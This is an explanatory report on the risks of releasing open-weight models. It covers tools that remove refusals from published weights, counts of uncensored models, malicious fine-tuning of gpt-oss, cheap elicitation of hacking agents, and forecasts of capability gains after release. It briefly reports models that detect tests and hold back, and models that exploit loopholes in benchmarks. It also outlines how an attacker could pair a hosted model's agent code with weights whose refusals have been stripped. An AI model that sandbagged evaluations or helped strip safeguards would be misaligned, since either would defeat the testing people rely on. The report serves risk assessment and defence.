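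Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, and the program came out in 2025. The published weights did not change, but a task that had needed a skilled person became one that a newspaper reporter could finish in minutes. The program already existed when Gemma 4 was released, so the delay almost vanished. A method that takes years to develop for one generation of models is available on the first day for the next, so a developer can't assume that its model will have the period of safety that earlier ones had.

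Removing refusals exposes abilities a model already has but adds no new ones, so a model that knows little about pathogens will still give poor answers about them. The 90 minutes measure how long the safeguards lasted, and serious harm could take much longer to occur.

The number of altered models has grown as they have become easier to make. According to WXXI News, a Hugging Face search returned about 600 in 2024 and more than 6,000 in May 2026. The same search gave CBS News its figure of more than 8,000 in October 2026. The program's maker claimed to the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads in total. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, identified 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or under 2%. The number newly created rose from 42 in April 2023,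 the month after the LLaMA leak, to 872 in March 2025.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count. The researchers searched Hugging Face with 55 terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the resulting 17,727 candidates and discarded about 30% as false positives. The remaining 12,360 repositories break down as follows.

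| Type of repository | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 | 66% |
| Original altered models | 3,471 | 28% |
| Merges of several models | 547 | 4% |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 | 1% |

Without the compressed copies, the 12,000 uncensored models come to about 4,000, including merges, and many of those will be versions of the same few popular releases. The compressed copies still matter because they are smaller files that run on weaker machines, and there are more than two for every original. If Hugging Face deleted an altered model, its compressed copies would remain until someone found and deleted those too. The researchers also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model, so people can end up with one without searching for it.

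In a release decision, trained refusals should count for almost nothing against determined users and little against casual ones, unless the developer has found a safeguard that survives modification. Google told the Financial Times that the problem affects all open models and that it runs rigorous safety evaluations before launch. Those evaluations are useful only to the extent that they correctly anticipate who will use the model and in what form.

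### Gaps and biases in the evidence

The date when misuse is documented depends on when somebody looked for it, and a model nobody has studied can look harmless. Microsoft was watching how people used its speech model and reported misuse within days. Stanford's report on Stable Diffusion appeared in December 2023 because researchers had investigated the training data.

The evidence WXXI News collected on open models is anecdotal because developers receive no records from downloaded copies. Several people on X said they had used altered models to make pornography. Someone in a chat room that supports Islamic State claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, one user asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended the program the Financial Times tested. These statements show interest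 and intention, but they don't establish that a crime took place or that the criminal needed the model.

The lack of records also distorts comparisons between open and closed models. Anthropic could detect the weapons-related use of Claude because it runs the model, whereas the same use of a downloaded model might leave no trace. A list of known incidents would therefore make closed models look worse relative to open ones than they are. A model may have few incidents on such a list because nobody could monitor its use.

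Counts of altered models are easier to obtain, but they measure supply rather than misuse. Download counts do not show how many people use a model, because automated systems may fetch the same file many times. Averages also mislead. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model, but a single model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, accounts for 20 million. That model is Mistral AI's own original release, so the study evidently counts some unaltered models. Many users of uncensored models also have lawful reasons. Schwartz mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska says that police may use such models to simulate attacks. The counts therefore greatly overstate misuse, though they understate supply because they omit private copies and models on other sites.

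The well-known withdrawal cases are a biased sample of all releases. Journalists wrote about LLaMA and WizardLM-2 because the copies spread. If a small team notices a flaw in its model and deletes it an hour after uploading it, before anyone has downloaded it, the withdrawal succeeds and nobody reports it. Özcan and colleagues put the number of text-generation models on Hugging Face at more than 200,000 in 2025, and deletion may well work for many of the obscure ones. But people download models that are among the strongest available at once, so the famous cases are still a fair guide to the releases that matter most.

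Özcan and colleagues also point out that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warn against mistaking this for evidence of safety. The warning is right about small and hidden harms, which could be common without being counted, but it goes too far for catastrophes, which would be hard to miss. Several years without one is some evidence that the models published so far do not make mass harm easy with the methods people have had. It is weak evidence about a more capable model, and weaker still about what people will be able to do with today's models in 2029.

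## Testing what the weights can do on release day in an attacker's hands

Past releases are a poor guide to what a new and stronger model can do, so its developer has to test the weights before publishing them. The results depend heavily on which attacker the testers imitate, because a team with a million dollars of computing will get very different performance from the same weights than someone typing questions into the finished model.

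### Why a test of the shipped model gives only a lower bound

Developers of open models have often estimated the danger by counting how many unsafe requests the model refuses. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this measures the model as released, but a determined attacker will modify it.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b show how misleading refusals can be. One test asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained away the refusals and improved the model's biology, it scored above the experts. Taking the zero as a measure of the model's knowledge would have been a serious error. That error is probably larger for bigger models, since Tse and colleagues cite evidence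 that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them widens with scale.

If testers get the weights to do something, they have proved that the weights can do at least that much, but if they fail, however hard they tried, another team might still succeed. Strictly speaking, then, tests that modify the weights raise the lower bound on the worst case, although Tse and colleagues describe them as giving a tighter upper bound. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

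A careful tester can still claim that an attacker with stated skills, data and money, using the methods available at the time, did not get the model to do the harmful task. The description of the attacker is part of the result because the claim means very little without it.

### Specifying the attacker

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open model into four tiers. The right-hand column below suggests what a test would need to include to represent each tier.

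| Tier | What they can do | What a test would include |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model unmodified, with published jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusals) and ready-made bypass tools | Known jailbreaks and copies that others have already altered |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit the weights on one machine with public tools | Cheap fine-tuning with public tools |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune the whole model and build agent programs around it | A purpose-built agent program and full fine-tuning |
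| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, private data, money and computing comparable to the developer's | The developer's own best training methods |

A company that hosts its model can try to screen out the upper tiers of attackers, but published weights reach all four tiers at once. Because a strong team can pass its modified copy to everyone else, testers should normally match the abilities of the strongest plausible attacker. Results for the lower tiers still help show how many people could cause harm without waiting for help.

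*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes attackers in more detail than four labels can. It uses six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each has four or five levels. Money runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months.

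Two of Zhang's hypothetical attackers show why the detail matters, because both might be called "moderately capable" but they call for different tests. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has little money and plans for several months. The other is a criminal group of five with moderate funds, reasonable skill with AI and about a week to spend. The researcher already knows the biology and would mostly want help with planning, so Zhang suggests testing multi-step planning with trained biologists as participants. The criminals lack knowledge of their targets, so a test should measure whether the model supplies it over several sessions.

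Developers seldom specify this much. Zhang read the safety policies of twelve AI developers in April 2026. Magic, a small company, described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Microsoft wrote of "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" actors without specifying their hacking skills or budgets. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either cyber attacks or weapons of mass destruction, the two areas Zhang examined. Most of the twelve are best known for closed models, while DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major open-weight developers, had largely published no such policies. Two companies can therefore both report that their model gives "low-skilled" attackers little help, even though they measured different things.

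Zhang's scheme is unproven in practice, and Zhang acknowledges that its top funding levels are based on a handful of cases. For now, it is useful as a form to fill in before testing starts, because an empty box is hard to overlook.

### OpenAI's malicious version of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imitated an attacker near the top of both scales. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Under its safety policy, OpenAI tracks biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The researchers left out self-improvement because they judged that the model was far from dangerous in that area and that further training was unlikely to change this.

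They then trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Rewarding the model for answering unsafe requests cut its refusals to almost nothing without reducing its general ability. For biology, they trained it further with specialist material and practice using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text by breaking into or decoding a small system.

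The researchers compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both areas. In biology they also compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three leading open models of the time.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the malicious training | Large gains on many tests, partly from ending refusals | A slight gain, within the margin of error |
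| Against o3 | One point better on one in-house test, worse on the others, and about equal on outside tests | No better on any test |
| Against the open models | Generally the strongest, by small margins | Not compared |

The outside tests came from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. The malicious version scored about 3 to 5 points higher on them than DeepSeek's model with a browser. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival models for harm, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

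The cybersecurity result is harder to interpret. In the most realistic tests, which simulate small computer networks, every model including o3 scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried other kinds of training and ways of choosing among several answers, but none added more than four percentage points. They attribute this to the extensive training that gpt-oss had already received. The model failed mostly for reasons that had little to do with hacking, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling its tools and giving up on promising approaches. They also note that they used simple agent programs, although other research had raised scores with more elaborate ones, so it is unclear how much the low scores reflect the model's limits and how much they reflect the testing methods.

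OpenAI published the weights in August 2025. According to Wallace and colleagues, the findings contributed to that decision, but the study did not try to determine the level of risk, and OpenAI also weighed possible attacks and safeguards. The researchers judged the added risk small, but warned that a series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level even if no single release stood out. Because OpenAI was testing a model it wanted to release, the outside tests and the published list of limitations are important to the study's credibility.

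### What eight hours of computing can add

An attacker can do a good deal with much less money. In the Princeton-led study *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, at a cost of under $36. The attacker started from a single open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and had no help from a stronger model or outside information.

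The researchers varied five things: the number of attempts, the length of each attempt, the task instructions, the weights and the agent program's workflow. The main test was 36 puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students. The original agent solved 58% of them on a single attempt. The best approach was to have the model revise its own instructions after each failure. Within the eight hours, this improved the success rate by more than 40%, which implies a rate above 81%. Fine-tuning the model on only 33 of its own successful solutions also helped on puzzles it had not seen, though longer training on the same examples made its attempts less varied.

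Much of the gain comes from repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Retrying works well in hacking because the attacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked.

An attacker can test a copied program on a private machine as often as the budget permits, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues found smaller gains where the attacker has only one chance, and they recommend testing the two situations separately. OpenAI's researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of professional-level puzzles. A patient attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy, but doing so on a live system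 would attract attention.

Extra attempts and longer runs brought diminishing returns. Wei and colleagues saw the agent get stuck and repeat the same command, so more time helped it little. They recommend that testers increase the number and length of attempts until scores stop rising, and publish evidence of the plateau. A plateau shows that more of the same effort would add little, but a different method could still raise scores.

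The two studies used different baselines and puzzles, which helps explain why $36 bought a large improvement at Princeton while OpenAI's far larger budget bought almost none in cybersecurity. Princeton measured its gain from one attempt per puzzle, whereas OpenAI's scores already counted a puzzle as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeded. OpenAI also started from a model with much more training in this kind of work and tested it on harder puzzles. It is therefore hard to predict one model's percentage gain from another's, and a developer has to measure its own.

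### Tests of open models released in 2026

During the staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, Z.AI published the model's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It is unclear whether anyone tested the model by fine-tuning it for harm during the two weeks of evaluation before the weights were released. Such a test is necessary under the framework that Z.AI co-wrote, so it would be useful for the company to say whether one was done.

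Government testers examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, before the company published its weights. TechInformed reports that they set it 41 tasks based on flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks. Refusals are unlikely to explain the difference, because the testers had switched off the external safeguards on the closed American models, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. But the testers ran only a selection of their tests, and their overall estimate rests on a single benchmark. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, reports results on a range of programming benchmarks. It is unclear whether the company tested a malicious version.

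The same question is open for Meta's Muse Glimmer and Mistral AI's Mistral Large 4. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, covers chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta designed to run locally. Models of this size are relatively cheap to fine-tune, so Tse's skilled developers can modify them, as can large teams.

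A government test does not necessarily fill the gap. When CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed the earlier GLM-5.2, it measured resistance to prompt-based jailbreaks and found the model potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models. That result is useful to a company choosing a customer-service model, but it is very little help in judging what an attacker who holds the weights could do.

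A developer might skip malicious fine-tuning partly because of its cost. Casper and colleagues note that the computing it requires makes it especially hard to test the thousands of open models in circulation. But the Princeton experiment cost less than a restaurant meal for two in many cities, so even a small developer can afford to check whether a little effort quickly improves its model.

### How a release-day test goes wrong

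The most obvious failure is weak elicitation, which can come from badly worded tasks, a crude agent program or refusals left in place. It usually shows up in the records of individual attempts. If the model refuses, runs out of time or has trouble using its tools, the test has not measured the dangerous skill. A score that jumps after a small change to the instructions is another warning sign. Wallace and colleagues examined their model's failures this way and learned that general weaknesses were holding it back.

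If the budget is too small, testing stops while scores are still rising, which is visible in a curve of success against attempts or computing but not in a single figure. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that larger computing budgets go with higher success on cyber tasks and that earlier tests had underestimated attackers by using too little computing. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that Z.AI's model solved 105 of 869 tasks (about 12%) on a benchmark called ExploitGym with a two-hour budget, but few serious attackers would stop after two hours. Z.AI also claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This is the company's own claim and is about finding flaws, not exploiting them, but it is a reason not to read the 12% score as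 harmless.

A benchmark is saturated when models of different strength all score so near the top that it can no longer distinguish them. On one multiple-choice test of practical biological knowledge, Zhang notes, the best models in OpenAI's study came within five points of human experts. Such a test cannot provide reassurance about a stronger model. Even extensive testing can be inconclusive. In February 2026, Anthropic said that such testing had not let it confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A test can also be too hard. When every model scores zero, as on OpenAI's simulated networks, nobody can tell whether the next small improvement will bring the first success.

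Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. A model that detects a test might behave more cautiously and score below its real ability. Testers can look for signs of this by comparing results on obviously artificial tasks with results on realistic ones, and by reading the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. Fine-tuning that rewards success trains the model to perform in the setting where it might hold back, so it probably reduces the problem but may not eliminate it.

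Models also exploit loopholes in tests, which can inflate their scores. noze describes an exploit benchmark where only 36% to 83% of successes, depending on the model, used the flaw the designers had intended. The other successes may still reflect real skill at finding another way in, so testers need to examine them before discounting them. To prevent the simplest kind of cheating, OpenAI blocked web pages that contained solutions to its puzzles.

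### What even a perfect test would leave out

Even if testers avoided all these errors and found the most that any attacker could get from the weights on release day, they would not know how many people would try to misuse them or whether those people would be caught. They also would not know what rival models and defenders will be able to do two years later, which affects how much harm the release adds.

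Even a perfect test would miss gains from methods developed after release day. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, and Z.AI attributes all the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). An outside team could have attempted the same kind of training on the published GLM-5.2 weights, though it might not have matched Z.AI's results. A test of GLM-5.2 in June would have missed any gains that depended on training material built afterwards.

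## Estimating how much the same weights will gain after release

To predict what published weights will be able to do in two years, a developer has to estimate the gains from methods that nobody has invented yet. The best guide is how much earlier methods improved earlier models. The developer needs a common unit to compare those gains and evidence of how quickly they arrive to turn them into a forecast.

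### Gains measured in training compute

Ten more points on a mathematics test and ten more on a translation test may represent very different amounts of progress. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed comparing such gains by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and models generally score higher with more of it. The researchers applied this method to post-training enhancements, which are techniques that raise performance after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, tools or a better agent program.

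The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C and record its score without the enhancement.
2. Add the enhancement and record the new score.
3. Estimate C′, the compute a similar model would need to reach the new score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

Toolformer, for example, is a 2023 language model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. Training the original model took about 1.5 × 10²² operations, while GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, took about 3.1 × 10²³, roughly 20 times as many. Toolformer still beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates. Without tools, the small model would have needed more than 20 times its training compute to do as well on those tests, so the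 gain was above 20. Fine-tuning it to use the tools took about 10¹⁹ operations, around 0.1% of the original training.

The same tools helped less on other tasks. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model trained with only seven times as much compute. On translation, it showed no significant improvement even though it could call a translation tool, so its gain there was 1, equivalent to no extra training compute.

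Davidson's team went through fourteen enhancements in published papers. These six give an idea of the spread:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | None to over 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
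| Generating 100 answers and letting a trained checker choose | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| An elaborate agent program (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

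Most of the estimated gains were above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

These figures are out of date because developers now routinely train models to reason step by step, use tools and follow instructions before releasing them. Someone who publishes weights in 2026 can't expect the same enhancements to add as much. Later gains have to come from methods that the model doesn't already include at release.

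### Where the unit misleads

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they put little confidence in any single estimate. Toolformer and GPT-3 differ in design and training data as well as in compute, so tools may not explain the whole gap between them. The figure for step-by-step prompting is probably too high because it comes from PaLM, a Google model whose largest version had too little training for its size. That made extra compute look less useful than it was, and the team got much lower estimates from newer models.

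The largest estimated gains are the least informative. For Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific papers, the researchers fitted a simple curve of score against compute on a hard mathematics benchmark and estimated a gain equivalent to 1,200,000 times more compute. They regarded some of these estimates as implausible. Such a figure mostly means that extra compute barely raised scores on that benchmark, so almost any improvement looks enormous when converted into compute.

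The unit can't be used for tasks that no model can do without an enhancement. A bare language model cannot break into a network, because it can only produce text. It would score zero however much compute went into training it, so C′ has no value. This matters for release decisions because many of the worrying tasks need an agent program. Davidson's team suggests comparing one agent program with another, but in 2023 they had little data for this.

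Authors also tend to report benchmarks on which their method does well, which can overstate the gain. But larger models often benefit more from an enhancement than smaller ones, so a gain measured on a small model may understate the gain for a large one. The cost column leaves out labour. One of the better mathematics checkers took only about 0.001% of the training compute, but it relied on people labelling 800,000 steps of reasoning, which would take thousands of hours.

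Despite these faults, the estimates are strong evidence that a model's scores can rise after release. They don't show how gains build up over time, which is what forecasters most need to know, and Davidson and colleagues left that question to future work.

### Seven thousand models built on known amounts of compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Harvard and Stanford have since collected much better data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 checkpoints, or saved versions of models, released between 2022 and 2026. Most were fine-tuned by outsiders or developers from a much smaller number of base models. The team estimated the compute used to pre-train each base model. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage of training. For each benchmark, the team then drew a curve with 98% of the models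 below it. The curve shows roughly the best score that competent people have got with a given amount of pre-training compute.

To see whether the curves moved, the researchers divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted a curve to the models from one period and measured what share of the next period's models fell below it. If the curve had not moved, that share would be 98%. It stayed within two percentage points of 98% on four benchmarks, which cover graduate-level science, broad professional knowledge, reasoning about long stories, and a mixed set of difficult puzzles. Newer models scored above the curve more often than expected in advanced mathematics and, to a lesser extent, in following detailed instructions.

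A rising curve does not prove that old weights improved, because a newer base model may perform better with the same compute if its developer used better data. The team later tested this more directly by evaluating about 2,400 more open-weight models that had never been on the leaderboard, including many released after it closed in March 2025. Among the models released after the closure, the team separated those built on base families already on the leaderboard from those built on new families. Only the models from the old families are evidence of what happens to weights after release.

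The curves fitted to early 2025 still marked the upper limit for later models, with exceptions mainly in mathematics, where several models scored well above the curve. Most of that advance came from models with a lot of pre-training compute, and the researchers saw little sign of a general rise among models with less. So a further year of public work on the older model families doesn't seem to have raised their best scores much on the other five benchmarks. If that held for dangerous abilities too, a thorough release-day test of a small model would miss fairly little of what it could later do.

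One reason not to rely too heavily on this estimate is that the 98% line deliberately ignores the few most successful models, because an isolated high score often comes from training on the test questions. One version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, scored 48% in advanced mathematics when the next best version scored 8%. Discounting such cases makes sense when predicting typical results, but it is riskier when judging a release, because a single genuine breakthrough would be enough to spread the capability if its maker shared the file.

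The team also ran every new model through the leaderboard's standard procedure, so its results reflect changes to the weights but not better agent programs. The base models that appear most often in its list have between 1 and 34 billion weights, far fewer than the largest open models. The benchmarks cover schoolwork and puzzles. Thousands of people compete for high scores on those, but few openly fine-tune models for attacks on hospitals, so fine-tuning may have more room to improve performance on dangerous tasks.

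A cleaner test would follow one set of weights over time. The leaderboard has enough data for this, with between 113 and 197 versions of Llama 3 8B, another Meta model, in each of the four periods. Plotting the best version's score in each period would show how much performance people gained from the same released weights.

*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) compares several training methods on identical starting weights and shows that the choice of method still matters a great deal. It uses Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model that Alibaba published in 2025. On problems from a 2025 competition for strong high-school mathematicians, the model solved 19.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on text, 28.1% after a standard form of reinforcement learning, and 35.2% after the researchers' own method. On graduate-level science questions, the same three methods led to scores of 31.8%, 36.9% and 40.9%. The researchers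 were promoting a new method, and their results don't show how much of the difference could have been achieved in 2025.

### Helper programs written by stronger models

Weights can also become more capable without any further training. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (August 2026), Qian, Zhao and colleagues had strong models write helper programs for weaker ones. A helper program decides how to put each question to the weak model, checks the form of its answer, and may answer some questions itself.

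The weak model in most runs was GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. It had to work out what characters in a story know, believe or want, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Each strong model, or builder, got 195 sample questions with answers and could revise its program any number of times. The researchers then ran the finished program on 3,900 hidden questions.

| Who wrote the helper program | Average accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini |
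|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.488 |
| GPT-5.4-mini itself | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.5, working in the Cursor coding environment | 0.855 |
| People, using an existing design for this kind of test | 0.939 |

All 57 runs with GPT-5.4-mini as the weak model beat the unaided score. The builder's skill mattered much more than how often it tested its program. When the team gave one builder, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, more time to reason while writing, the weak model's average rose from 0.711 to 0.856.

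This seems to mean that every new strong model makes older ones more capable, because it can write better helper programs for them. But in some runs, the programs answered most of the questions themselves. In the five GPT-5.5 runs for which Qian and colleagues published a breakdown, ordinary code and fixed rules answered between 78% and 99% of the questions without consulting the weak model. In one run by Opus 4.7, the code answered every question and scored 0.879. The weak model, GPT-5.4-mini, contributed nothing, so this result shows only that Opus 4.7 could write a program to solve this set of tests. Some other runs used the weak model much more. In one by Claude Sonnet 4.6, code handled 46% of the questions, and the total score was still 0.870.

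The experiment is good evidence that newer models can improve the performance of a whole system built around older ones, but much weaker evidence that they increase what the older weights themselves contribute. For misuse, the whole system's performance is what matters, since a successful break-in harms a hospital just as much whether it relied mainly on the old weights or the new code. The distinction still matters to the developer, because the code might have worked just as well with any other open model, in which case publishing these weights added little.

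An attacker who can use GPT-5.5 may still want an old open model, because a hosted model may refuse the harmful task and its developer may notice the attempt. The attacker could instead ask GPT-5.5 for a general program that plans steps, runs commands and checks results. That request looks like ordinary software work. The attacker could then run the program privately with open weights whose refusals someone has already removed. Qian's team did not try anything like this, and none of the models it helped was open-weight.

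The method also needs examples with known answers, and it works best where a rule can settle the question. Accuracy stayed near 70% on the hardest questions, which asked about characters' beliefs about one another's beliefs, nested four levels deep. The result of a hacking attempt can be checked at once, while a step in making a pathogen may take weeks to check in a laboratory.

It is not clear whether strong or weak models gain more from help. In the August experiment, GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.262 on average, while Google's stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 0.110 and sometimes did worse with help than without. *Hermes* (2024), a study of helper programs for managing telephone networks, found the reverse. A full set of helper steps raised Llama 3.1 70B from 0% to 25% on two tasks and the larger Llama 3.1 405B from 5% to 45%. The results may differ because Gemini 3.5 Flash already answered 76%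 of the questions correctly and had little left to gain, while both Llama models began near zero. Dangerous tasks that today's open models mostly fail are more like the telephone tasks.

### Drawing out an ability and creating one

Some of these gains come from abilities the model already had, and others from new ones. The distinction helps in forecasting because testers can look for existing abilities on release day. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, base it on what a model can practically produce with a limited budget of attempts, search and training. They call training elicitation if it makes such behaviour more frequent, and creation if it brings new behaviour within reach. Training by copying examples can do either, and so can training by rewarding success.

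Their argument rests on a formula for training that rewards good answers while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward that is higher than that of a wrong one by an amount *d*, and let *β* stand for how strongly the training resists change. Ideal training then gives

new odds of a correct answer = old odds × e^(*d*/*β*).

If a model finds a working attack in 1 of 1,000 attempts, training at *d*/*β* = 4 multiplies the odds by about 55, and the model then succeeds about 5% of the time. Training at *d*/*β* = 7 multiplies the original odds by about 1,100, and the model succeeds about 52% of the time. A modest change in the training makes a rare success common, which looks like a new ability on a benchmark. But if the model initially finds the attack once in a billion attempts, training at *d*/*β* = 7 raises the rate only to about one in a million,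 which is still too rare to be useful.

This suggests that testers can, on release day, look for signs of later gains by having the model try each dangerous task thousands of times and checking for rare successes as well as the average result. Later training could plausibly make the model reliable at any task it manages even occasionally. The Princeton team's repeated attempts on hacking puzzles already come close to such a test.

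A task the model never manages is harder to interpret, because the model can gain new abilities from outside, such as by learning from a stronger model's demonstrations or practicing with tools. Davidson and colleagues point out that learning from a stronger model cannot improve the strongest existing model, since it has no teacher. This limit stops applying to published weights once stronger models exist. The best open model of 2026 may have no better teacher at release but several by 2028.

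Li and Liu's work is a position paper and they tested none of this. They say there is no single correct measure of what is within reach. It also depends on the budget, so when computing gets cheaper, behaviour that was out of reach becomes reachable with the same weights.

### Rating a model by its training compute

If nobody can know on release day what people will eventually get a model to do, perhaps a judgement should rest on measures that stay fixed. The forum commenter who wrote about Llama 3 405B reached this conclusion and proposed training compute and perplexity. The commenter estimated that about 1,000 worked solutions, published in February 2025, would be enough to turn the July 2024 model into one that reasons at length.

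Llama 3.1 405B has since had such training. Hermes 4 405B, a fine-tuned version from August 2025, can answer either directly or after a long stretch of reasoning. According to the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), it solved 78.1% of the 2025 competition problems with reasoning and 10.6% without. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 70.6% and 39.4%. The lower figures also come from the 2025 model, so they are only a rough stand-in for what the weights could do in July 2024. Still, a careful tester in 2024 would have had little chance of seeing a score near 78%, because the methods for training a model this way became public later.

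The result supports the comment's warning about later gains, and so, to some extent, do the data on 7,000 checkpoints. Zhang's team found that the best attainable scores rose steadily with pre-training compute, but the raw scores of base models often did not. A larger base model sometimes scored below a smaller one before fine-tuning but had more potential. Ranking two new base models by their release-day scores could therefore put them in the wrong order, and compute would be the safer guide.

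Training compute, though, has serious gaps as a substitute for a forecast. The compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B stayed the same from 2024 to 2025 while what people could do with the weights changed greatly, so the figure can't be used to predict when a gain will come or how large it will be. Two teams can also get very different results from models of the same size. Cogito 405B, another model with 405 billion weights, solved 32.7% of the same competition problems when it reasoned, less than half of Hermes 4's score. Zhang and colleagues found that, among the leading models on public rankings, those with more compute did better at graduate-level science, but found no sign that they did better at mathematics.

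Training compute also doesn't reflect what the training data contained. If two developers used the same amount of compute but one removed most material about dangerous pathogens, both models would get the same rating. Training compute therefore can't supply a forecast, and is most useful for deciding which releases deserve a careful one.

### Harms limited by knowledge and harms limited by reasoning

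Some harmful tasks are hard mainly because few people know the necessary facts. Others need a long chain of correct steps, most of them based on facts that anyone can find. There is some evidence that, after release, the same weights gain capability at different speeds on these two kinds of task.

Hermes 4's reasoning mode raised its competition mathematics score sevenfold but made very little difference on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions (25.8% with reasoning against 22.1% without), because a model cannot work out by reasoning a fact it never learned. In the checkpoint study, base models already scored close to the best attainable level on a broad test of professional knowledge, whereas fine-tuning added a lot in mathematics. For models with 13 billion weights in the latest period, the study estimated the best attainable scores at 94% in advanced mathematics and only 52% on the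 knowledge test, where larger models kept a clear lead. Those estimates include new base models, so they don't isolate gains on old weights.

A model can also gain knowledge in other ways. Toolformer's gain of more than 20 on factual questions came from looking things up, and a malicious developer can fine-tune on specialist documents, as OpenAI's testers did with gpt-oss. Both methods already exist, so a release-day test that includes web search and specialist material should find most of what the weights will ever contribute to harms that depend on written facts. Later methods can't supply facts that exist only in laboratories unless someone writes them down.

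A release-day test misses more of the later gains for harms limited by reasoning, because methods for improving reasoning have kept getting better. Most cyber attacks probably belong to this group, and they give quick feedback, which is ideal for further training. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning got much better results in biology than in hacking, which fits this pattern, though the testers explained the difference another way.

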